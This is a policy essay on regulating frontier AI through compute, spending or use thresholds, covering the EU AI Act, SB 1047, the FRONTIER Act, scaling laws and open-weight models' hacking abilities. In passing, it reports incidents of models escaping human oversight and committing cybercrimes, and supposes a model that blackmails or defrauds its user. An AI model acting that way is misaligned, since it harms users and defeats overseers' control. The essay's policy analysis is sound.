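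Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and does the thorough study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. A platform with 46 million users may be harmless, and the assessment is meant to determine whether it is.

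Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules should not depend on compute. Models of any size can infringe copyright or discriminate when used in hiring.

A filter could also use the number of users or a model's scores on standard tests, but a regulator can't know the number of users until people start using the model, or the scores until the developer has trained it. Some developers use *effective compute*, which adjusts the count of operations for better training methods. If a new method needs half the operations to reach the same performance, each operation counts double. Effective compute tracks ability more closely, but it depends on the measure of performance chosen, and outsiders can't easily check it. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

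Courts might consider training compute even where no law sets a threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that, in a lawsuit, a very large training run could be one sign that the developer should have foreseen harm.

### The European line

The EU's legal test is a model's ability, and training compute is a shortcut for assessing it. The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Recital 111* repeats this definition. *Article 51* presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

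A developer can contest the result. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. In the same notice, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Presumably a developer whose huge model is much weaker than its rivals could try this. The developer must prove its case, and the model keeps its classification if the Commission finds the arguments too weak.

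The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the compute used for training (or its cost, time or energy use) and the kinds of input and output, such as text. The later criteria cover the model's capabilities, its registered end users and its market reach. The law presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

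Heim and Koessler would count fewer operations than the Act does. The Act includes everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and, in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model, about 14%. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations on the main run and 3 × 10^24 on later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. The model would be over the threshold by the Act's count of 1.1 × 10^25, but under it by theirs. Their method is simpler, but it depends on later training staying small, so the Act's count looks like the safer choice. In autumn 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* was already suggesting that regulators might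 count reinforcement learning, because of models like OpenAI's o1.

A bigger problem is that the threshold is fixed, while the definition refers to the most advanced models, which get better every year. As of July 2024, developers had officially reported one model over 10^25 that was available in the EU, and researchers estimated that several more had crossed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds set above, at and below the frontier, and place the EU's at the frontier in 2024. It has since fallen below the frontier.

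The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a secondary rule that it adopts, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review was on the Commission's list for 2026, but by April the Commission had still not committed to an update. EU lawmakers amended the Act in summer 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but the threshold in the consolidated text of 27 July is still 10^25.

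Enforcement therefore began with the old threshold. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the start date as 2 August. Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent developers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

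It isn't obvious whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. One reason to lower it is that better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. But those methods and cheaper chips also bring smaller companies over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler expect it to rise if regulators learn that models just above it are fairly harmless. France and Germany's argument was about cost, and raising the threshold for that reason alone may let through models whose risks nobody has measured.

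### The American line and the veto

California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, so the model with 405 billion parameters exceeds the EU threshold but not the states'. The states' figure comes from Biden's 2023 order, where it was chosen to cover future models. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model trained with that much compute. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act has tests based on spending.

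California's legislators first tried to use the 10^26 threshold in Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which they passed in 2024. The bill covered models that took 10^26 operations to train and cost at least $100 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test was slightly harder to meet. As computing got cheaper, $100 million would have bought more operations, and the bill would have covered fewer models of a given size. The bill also treated a covered model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

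SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, under a new state board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, and so applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them.

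The objection is strongest for specialised models. AI tools for biology, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters more. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler doubt that such a threshold works for narrow tools, because so many people could afford to cross it. They would leave these models partly to other laws, conceding that a general compute threshold doesn't cover them.

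Defenders have a better answer for small general-purpose models. A month after the veto, Transformer replied that the threshold is meant to catch *anticipated* risks, from abilities that no model has yet but one may soon have. The most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so a new ability would probably appear in those models first. A regulator could set the threshold just above the current generation and test every model that crosses it. If the tests found nothing dangerous, the regulator could raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. A small model may well be more dangerous than some large one, but that undermines the method only if the small model gains a dangerous new ability before the largest models do.

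Transformer argues that without the filter, every new model would need the full set of tests, which only the largest companies could afford. Newsom wanted to protect innovation, but testing every model would be harder on startups than the bill he vetoed. In his veto message, he called for rules based on evidence about AI systems and their uses, but he didn't ask for universal testing or say how a regulator should choose which models to examine.

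The compute threshold would fail as a filter if a new training method let a small model reach a dangerous ability before any large one did. Transformer's fallback is a clause, like one in some versions of SB 1047, that also covers models as capable as those above the threshold. Transformer admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". Somebody has to test a small model to find out whether the clause covers it, though cheap standard tests might be enough to identify models that need a closer look.

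The filter also gives early warning of dangerous abilities, but only for a limited time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If dangerous abilities follow the same trend, an ability that first appears at 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 about two and a half years later, and developers could then build it into models that no American state covers. The article expresses the hope that people will use that time to prepare defences before the ability spreads.

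A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have. They mostly have to publish safety plans and report incidents. A crude threshold is easier to defend when it triggers so few requirements.

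## The case for regulating developers or uses instead of models

Compute thresholds and capability thresholds both apply to individual models, which some critics think is a mistake. One group would regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI, regardless of which of their models turns out to be dangerous. Another would regulate how people use AI, because the same model can be helpful or harmful depending on who uses it and for what.

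### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating companies. Their sample law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, counting only work on broadly capable models. The $1 billion figure is illustrative. They think only five to ten American firms are building frontier systems, so the law would apply to few companies.

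Proponents of regulating developers argue mainly that much of the danger does not come from any single model. A company might have one model that can carry out long projects by itself but lacks unpublished knowledge about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some of this knowledge. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the two together could be. A company can also run hundreds of small models as a team, each well under any compute threshold. Some failures don't involve a model's properties at all, such as a foreign government stealing a valuable training method or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

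Companies' own use of their models adds to the problem. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the testing group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else can. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. The risk depends partly on the model and partly on the other systems, strategies and staff involved.

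Some proponents of regulating developers compare them to banks. American regulators approve drugs individually, which makes sense because a drug takes years to develop and the manufacturer rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous after it ships. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so many financial rules depend on the size of the institution. The bank comparison suits models that developers run on their own servers and can keep monitoring. A model with published weights is more like a drug, since its developer can't supervise the copies.

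Ball and Ramakrishnan also have a strong objection to using capabilities as the legal trigger. If a company's duties begin when it discovers a dangerous ability, the company has a reason not to look for one. The public currently relies on these companies for much of what it knows about their models. A spending threshold reduces this incentive because the law applies whatever the company finds. But if a bad test result can keep a product off the market, even a company already covered by the law has a reason to test less rigorously.

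Ball and Ramakrishnan object to compute thresholds partly because it can be unclear what they cover. If a model keeps learning after release, it is unclear whether the computing power that runs it counts as training. A model above the threshold might also invent a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the law applies to the new model too. They could settle such questions, but different states might settle them differently. Officials can track a company's annual spending more easily, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to change more slowly than the technology.

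Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. A developer could report regularly on any major abilities or dangerous tendencies it found in the models it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a serious new risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the law should be beyond that. They describe a range from simple disclosure, through a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face.

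A developer could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Bank regulators and courts already have ways of treating companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that such a split would be hard to hide.

### How the FRONTIER Act combines the tests

The FRONTIER Act uses compute to decide which companies it covers and money to decide how much they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that such a mix could be a "sensible, intermediate step". Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026).

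The July text has three tiers, which Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out. Each tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model it releases; report critical safety incidents |
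| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass an outside audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

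The sums cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies, which should stop most attempts to split up the spending. A billion dollars over three years is about a third of the rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law.

The bill counts a company as large only if it passes both financial tests, so a developer that spent $5 billion on research but kept its models to itself and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor, even though secret internal use is one of the main reasons for regulating companies.

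The independent organisation has to judge whether the very large developers' precautions are adequate. The U.S. House bill counts precautions as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a level of risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful one. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill partly because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law and can adapt as models and safety practices change. The drawback of this flexibility is that assessors would have to weigh something like faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death, and two careful assessors could easily disagree.

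If the assessors find an imminent catastrophic risk, they have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only with a fresh finding. Breaking an order can cost a developer $10 million per violation per day. This power applies to every tier, so it would reach the secretive company in the example above if the Secretary found out about the danger.

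The July text lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must consider whether an increase is justified, taking account of better algorithms and hardware, among other things. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which only Congress could do. The restriction protects small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach, but it looks like a mistake if dangerous abilities require less and less compute.

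The bill soon drew calls for stronger rules. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems in response to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition letter asking the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and a continued right for states to pass stronger laws.

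The July text would have blocked new state duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of such duties. In effect, the federal government would have regulated developers, while states could still have regulated the people and businesses that use AI.

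By early December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version does not override stronger state laws, as the coalition demanded, but lacks the binding federal safety standards that the coalition also wanted. It still relies on independent organisations to assess models. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking.

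### What spending does not reveal

Regulators can use spending, like training compute, to identify which companies to watch, but it reveals very little about the risks of those companies' models. Suppose two developers each spend $2 billion a year. One has a model that can break into industrial control systems, and the other has a model that is mediocre at code but unusually good at winning people's trust. The two developers need different safeguards, but a rule based only on spending would impose the same requirements on both.

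Ball and Ramakrishnan can answer that the law would make both companies disclose what their models can do. This is a fair reply, but the companies would then still have to test their models' capabilities, and the regulator would still need good tests to choose the right safeguards.

Cheap models are a bigger problem. Even if a training run of 10^26 operations cost three times Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million, a company could train four such models in a year for less than $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act's compute test would at least put that company in the lowest tier. Neither the spending test nor the compute test would cover a small group that downloaded a capable model and used a little extra training to stop it from refusing requests.

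Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a spending test may be inadequate once dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit that they have no "very good answer". Governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about the harm to personal liberty and doubt that this would work for long without international cooperation. They are more confident that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They think the largest developers would still need supervision, because new kinds of danger would keep appearing at those companies first.

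### Regulating the use

One argument for focusing on uses is that the same message or piece of code may be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor therefore argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that nobody can settle whether a model is safe by examining the model alone. For example, a bank and a fraudster might send customers the same polite request to follow a link and confirm their details. The fraud lies in the linked website, which the model that wrote the message may never see.

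Ball and Ramakrishnan also say it is often unhelpful to call safety a "model property", because it depends on the systems and processes around the model. They therefore favor regulating developers, who build and run the largest of those systems. Someone who also thinks safety depends on context, but is more concerned with users such as fraudsters than with the developer's systems, will prefer rules on use.

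Context matters much more for manipulation than for hacking. It also matters for planning, which is as useful for a relief operation as for a robbery.

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan take a broader position in their November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They therefore urge governments to reform institutions, and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

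For the power company, resilience might mean fixing its software faster, separating the office network from the switches, and training staff to run the grid by hand. These defences would help whichever model an attacker used, including a cheap copy that no compute or spending test could catch. Resilience is also the measure Ball and Ramakrishnan most clearly favour for a world where dangerous abilities have spread. But replacing old equipment takes years, and an attacker needs only one company that hasn't done it.

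Resilience is different from a law on uses, and some laws on uses have been clumsy. Texas legislators considered one, House Bill 1709, until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect access to jobs, banking, healthcare and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the bill defined a "decision" very broadly. A company advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

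One argument for regulating developers is that use-based rules can be more burdensome, because they apply to far more people. The Texas bill is good evidence that a vague definition can make use-based rules burdensome. It is less relevant to extreme risks, since its main concern was discrimination. A narrower law could prohibit particular harmful uses, as European law already does for some kinds of manipulation.

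### When there is no user to regulate

Rules on use tend to work only after somebody has done something wrong. That may be good enough for many frauds, because police and banks can learn from the early cases and protect later victims. It is much less adequate for an attack that cuts off power to a whole region. A ban on misuse also becomes much harder to enforce once an ability has spread to thousands of people, some of them in countries that won't cooperate.

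Another difficulty arises when a model acts without a user's instruction. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that blackmails or defrauds the person using it. A rule aimed at users makes no sense there, because the user is the victim and probably could not have detected the problem, which developed during training. The coalition that wrote to the Senate cites recent incidents in which models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) describes a November forum at which legal scholars discussed how government should respond to the Hugging Face attack.

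Lawmakers could deal with some of these cases by treating the developer as a user of its own model. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh 2026), an analysis for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards should cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. The rule would then apply to an identifiable company before any customer had access. This answers the objection that use rules come too late, after release, but it also makes use rules closely resemble developer regulation.

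Regulators have already begun to place requirements on developers. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS, describes three regulatory frameworks that require frontier developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. Outsiders can see little of how companies use their best models, so unless an auditor can inspect the work, a report is only as reliable as the company's own checks.

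A rule on internal use also has to distinguish routine work from dangerous work. A developer might use the same coding model to write its payroll software and to redesign the training of its next model. The regulator would want a detailed report on the second project and not the first, but the two kinds of work can't be cleanly separated. Much of AI research is ordinary programming, and the risk depends on how much of that research the model can do without people checking the results.

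## Does training compute predict dangerous capabilities?

Compute thresholds are useful only if training compute helps predict what a model can do. A regulator might use a threshold to identify the first model with a dangerous ability, so that someone tests it before the ability spreads, or to cover every model that ever has the ability. Training compute is fairly good at identifying the first model but poor at identifying later ones.

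### Scaling laws

More compute makes models better in a fairly regular way, and researchers call the formulas that describe this *scaling laws*. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated one from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects, using the equation

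ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the share of right answers and C is the training compute. The "period" term captures improvements that the whole field shares, "developer" captures a company's lasting advantage, and "remainder" is whatever is peculiar to one model. They found that b is about 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A model that scored 50% would score about 69%.

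Compute matters most for the best models, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to it. They estimate that training compute grew nearly 5,000 times between Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start of their data, and GPT-4.5, the top model at the end. That may be too high. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10^27. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates 6.4 × 10^25, more than sixty times less. If Epoch's estimate is closer to the truth, compute explains less of the improvement.

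Compute is a much weaker guide to models in general, explaining only 32% of the differences in score across all 809 models and 45% among those from major developers. Even within one company, after adjusting for compute and release date, models near the top of the efficiency range use compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. On a test of difficult mathematics, the gap was 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers trained their models specifically for mathematics. A developer could do the same for hacking.

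A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes with a stated probability. It comes closer to measuring planning than MMLU-Pro, which doesn't measure planning. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports that time horizon rises steadily with training compute within two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family are trained in mostly the same way, unlike models across the wider market.

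### Better algorithms and data

Developers train equally good models with less compute by improving the models' design, filtering bad text out of the training data, and writing new data aimed at the skills they want. If the compute needed for some ability halves every *h* months, it falls to a tenth in *h* × log₂(10), or about 3.3*h*, months. An ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in 3.3 years if the requirement halves every 12 months, or in 2.2 years if it halves every 8 months.

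Both rates may be too slow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a given capability halves every 6 to 8 months, but other recent estimates are much faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold fall in that compute each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. It also cites the main result of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which is 6 times a year. The fastest serious estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

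| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1 year |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months |

The estimates differ so much partly because researchers have few models to work with and often have to guess the compute. A common method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. This can produce badly wrong estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. As Epoch AI points out, a line through those two models would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year.

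MIRI's figure of 60 has a milder form of this problem. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected on the forum LessWrong that the result depends mostly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with far less. This is a good objection to using the figure to measure how fast the best methods improve. It matters less to a regulator who wants to know how soon a model trained with less compute will match an existing model, since the existing model may well be inefficient. MIRI forecast a figure of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

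Small developers may not get the full benefit of these improvements. Two changes account for 88% of the gains from 2017 to 2023 that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured or extrapolated: the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. The Transformer's advantage over the older design grows with scale, from about 6 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If most improvements work like that, a developer with a small budget gains less from them, and a dangerous ability will take longer to reach models that are cheap to train.

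However, those experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and the results for larger models are extrapolations. Mertens and colleagues have more direct evidence that small models catch up. The compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold in roughly two years among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from either text that a large "teacher" model wrote or the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word, if the developer has access to them. Those probabilities contain much more information than the one word that appears at each position in ordinary text, so the student learns more from each operation.

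An early example of distillation was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's BERT language model. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Leading developers now use distillation routinely. Meta distilled the small and medium models in its Llama 4 family from a much larger one called Behemoth.

Distillation doesn't help anyone reach an ability first, because some model has to have the ability before another can copy it. The copy may also match the original better in some abilities than in others. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did much worse on hacking tests in July 2026 than the best American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense if Kimi K3 learned from public models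 that refuse most requests for exploits, since it would have had few good examples to copy. Nobody outside Moonshot can easily check whether it did.

### Reasoning training

A model learns to predict text in its main training run, called *pre-training*. Developers then improve it in other ways, called *post-training*. The form of post-training that matters most here is reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning on problems that the model works through step by step.

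OpenAI's o1 showed how much reasoning training can improve a model. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on difficult competition mathematics. By Mertens and colleagues' formula, 10% more pre-training compute would raise a score of 48% by less than one point. Some of o1's gain came from spending longer on each answer, so the comparison slightly overstates the effect of the training.

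Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on tests like these by about as much as they would have with ten times the compute. A reasoning model trained with 10^25 operations might therefore match an ordinary one trained with 10^26. Laws that count post-training compute still treat an operation spent on training a model to reason the same as any other, although it may add far more ability.

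Hacking ability can also improve without another pre-training run. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, using the same 700-billion-parameter base model as its June predecessor. Z.ai's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), attributes every gain to post-training. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of whether models can reproduce known software flaws, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 came behind those two models on a harder test of writing exploits. These are the developer's own results, and an outside comparison has been less favorable, but the model's hacking ability still improved within two months.

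### Compute spent on answers

Longer thinking, more attempts and better tools don't change a model's training compute, and the user decides how much to spend on them.

Attempting a long hacking task takes far less compute than training a model. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking with "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a model has to complete a chain of 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so an attempt that uses all 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, or two millionths of the EU's training threshold. Such an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated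 $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

At these prices, an attacker can afford to try again. Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one attempt out of ten. If that is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, ten more attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. In a real network, failed attempts might set off an alarm, but the simulation has no penalty for this.

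Software that lets the model run programs, keep notes and check its own work can also help. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that good software of this kind closed most of the gap between open-weight models and Anthropic's Opus on harder bug-finding tasks. Attackers will also find it easier to pay for long runs as the world's capacity to run AI agents grows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that this capacity rose 4.6 times in a year.

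### How far behind the open models are

Models that anyone can download are a few months behind the leading closed models. They would be much further behind if compute kept dangerous abilities in a few expensive models. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on general ability. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

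The lag in hacking is slightly longer. AISI compared GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, it matched models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI couldn't tell whether models got stuck on the network because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag for GLM-5.3 in October, although Z.ai's comparison was much more favourable.

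A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in what models can do. In July, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never developed an exploit that could run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

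Such differences don't last long. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five months later, in November. Kimi performed about as well as Mythos on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest network. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held while open models have become more capable.

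These lags show how quickly an ability becomes available without safeguards, but not how little compute it needs. GLM-5.3 has 700 billion parameters, and few groups could train a model that size. Some open-weight models may exceed the legal thresholds.

### Small models and Mythos

One company has claimed that very small models can match the frontier at finding software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and gave it only to selected partners. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort replied for AISLE, a company with its own flaw-finding system, that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. All eight models he tested, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, spotted the best-known flaw Mythos had found, which was in the FreeBSD operating system.

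AISLE gave the models a lot of help. It picked out the one function that contained the flaw, told the models that this function handled data arriving over the network, and asked them to assess it for vulnerabilities. Mythos had to find the function in an entire operating system. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, only one of the eight models worked out the full problem.

After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. AISLE then ran six models on the repaired code three times each, and they raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs. At that rate, scanning 1,000 functions without flaws would produce about 670 false reports. Fort concludes that the system around the model, which filters out such errors, matters more than the model. That may be true, but AISLE has a commercial interest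 in the conclusion because it sells such a system.

Semgrep, another security company, tested five models with fewer hints than AISLE had given. In *Needles and haystacks*, its testers gave the models the whole OpenBSD file and asked them to find the vulnerability. None gave a completely correct answer. The open-weight Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function in all eight attempts but presented it as the main problem only once. The three large closed models also failed, so the test is better evidence of how much AISLE's hints helped than of any advantage for large models.

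Fort also says that his tests don't show small models finding a flaw and exploiting it on their own. Mythos stood out at writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) places it about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Its lead at finding flaws is less clear, because its partners also received up to $100 million in credits for the search. In the power-company example, the developer set its threshold at writing a working exploit, and AISLE's results provide little evidence on whether a small model could cross it.

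### The first model and the later ones

Distillation needs a strong teacher, and reasoning training works best on a strong base model. Inventing better methods also takes compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a University of Chicago team's finding that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. These requirements give large developers a head start, and Epoch AI expects new abilities to keep appearing where spending on compute is highest.

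However, the first model with an ability may not come from the largest training run. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, both models were below the American states' threshold of 10^26. But the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and if it is that much too low, GPT-4.5 was above the threshold. A threshold is therefore safer if it is set some way below the compute used in the largest runs.

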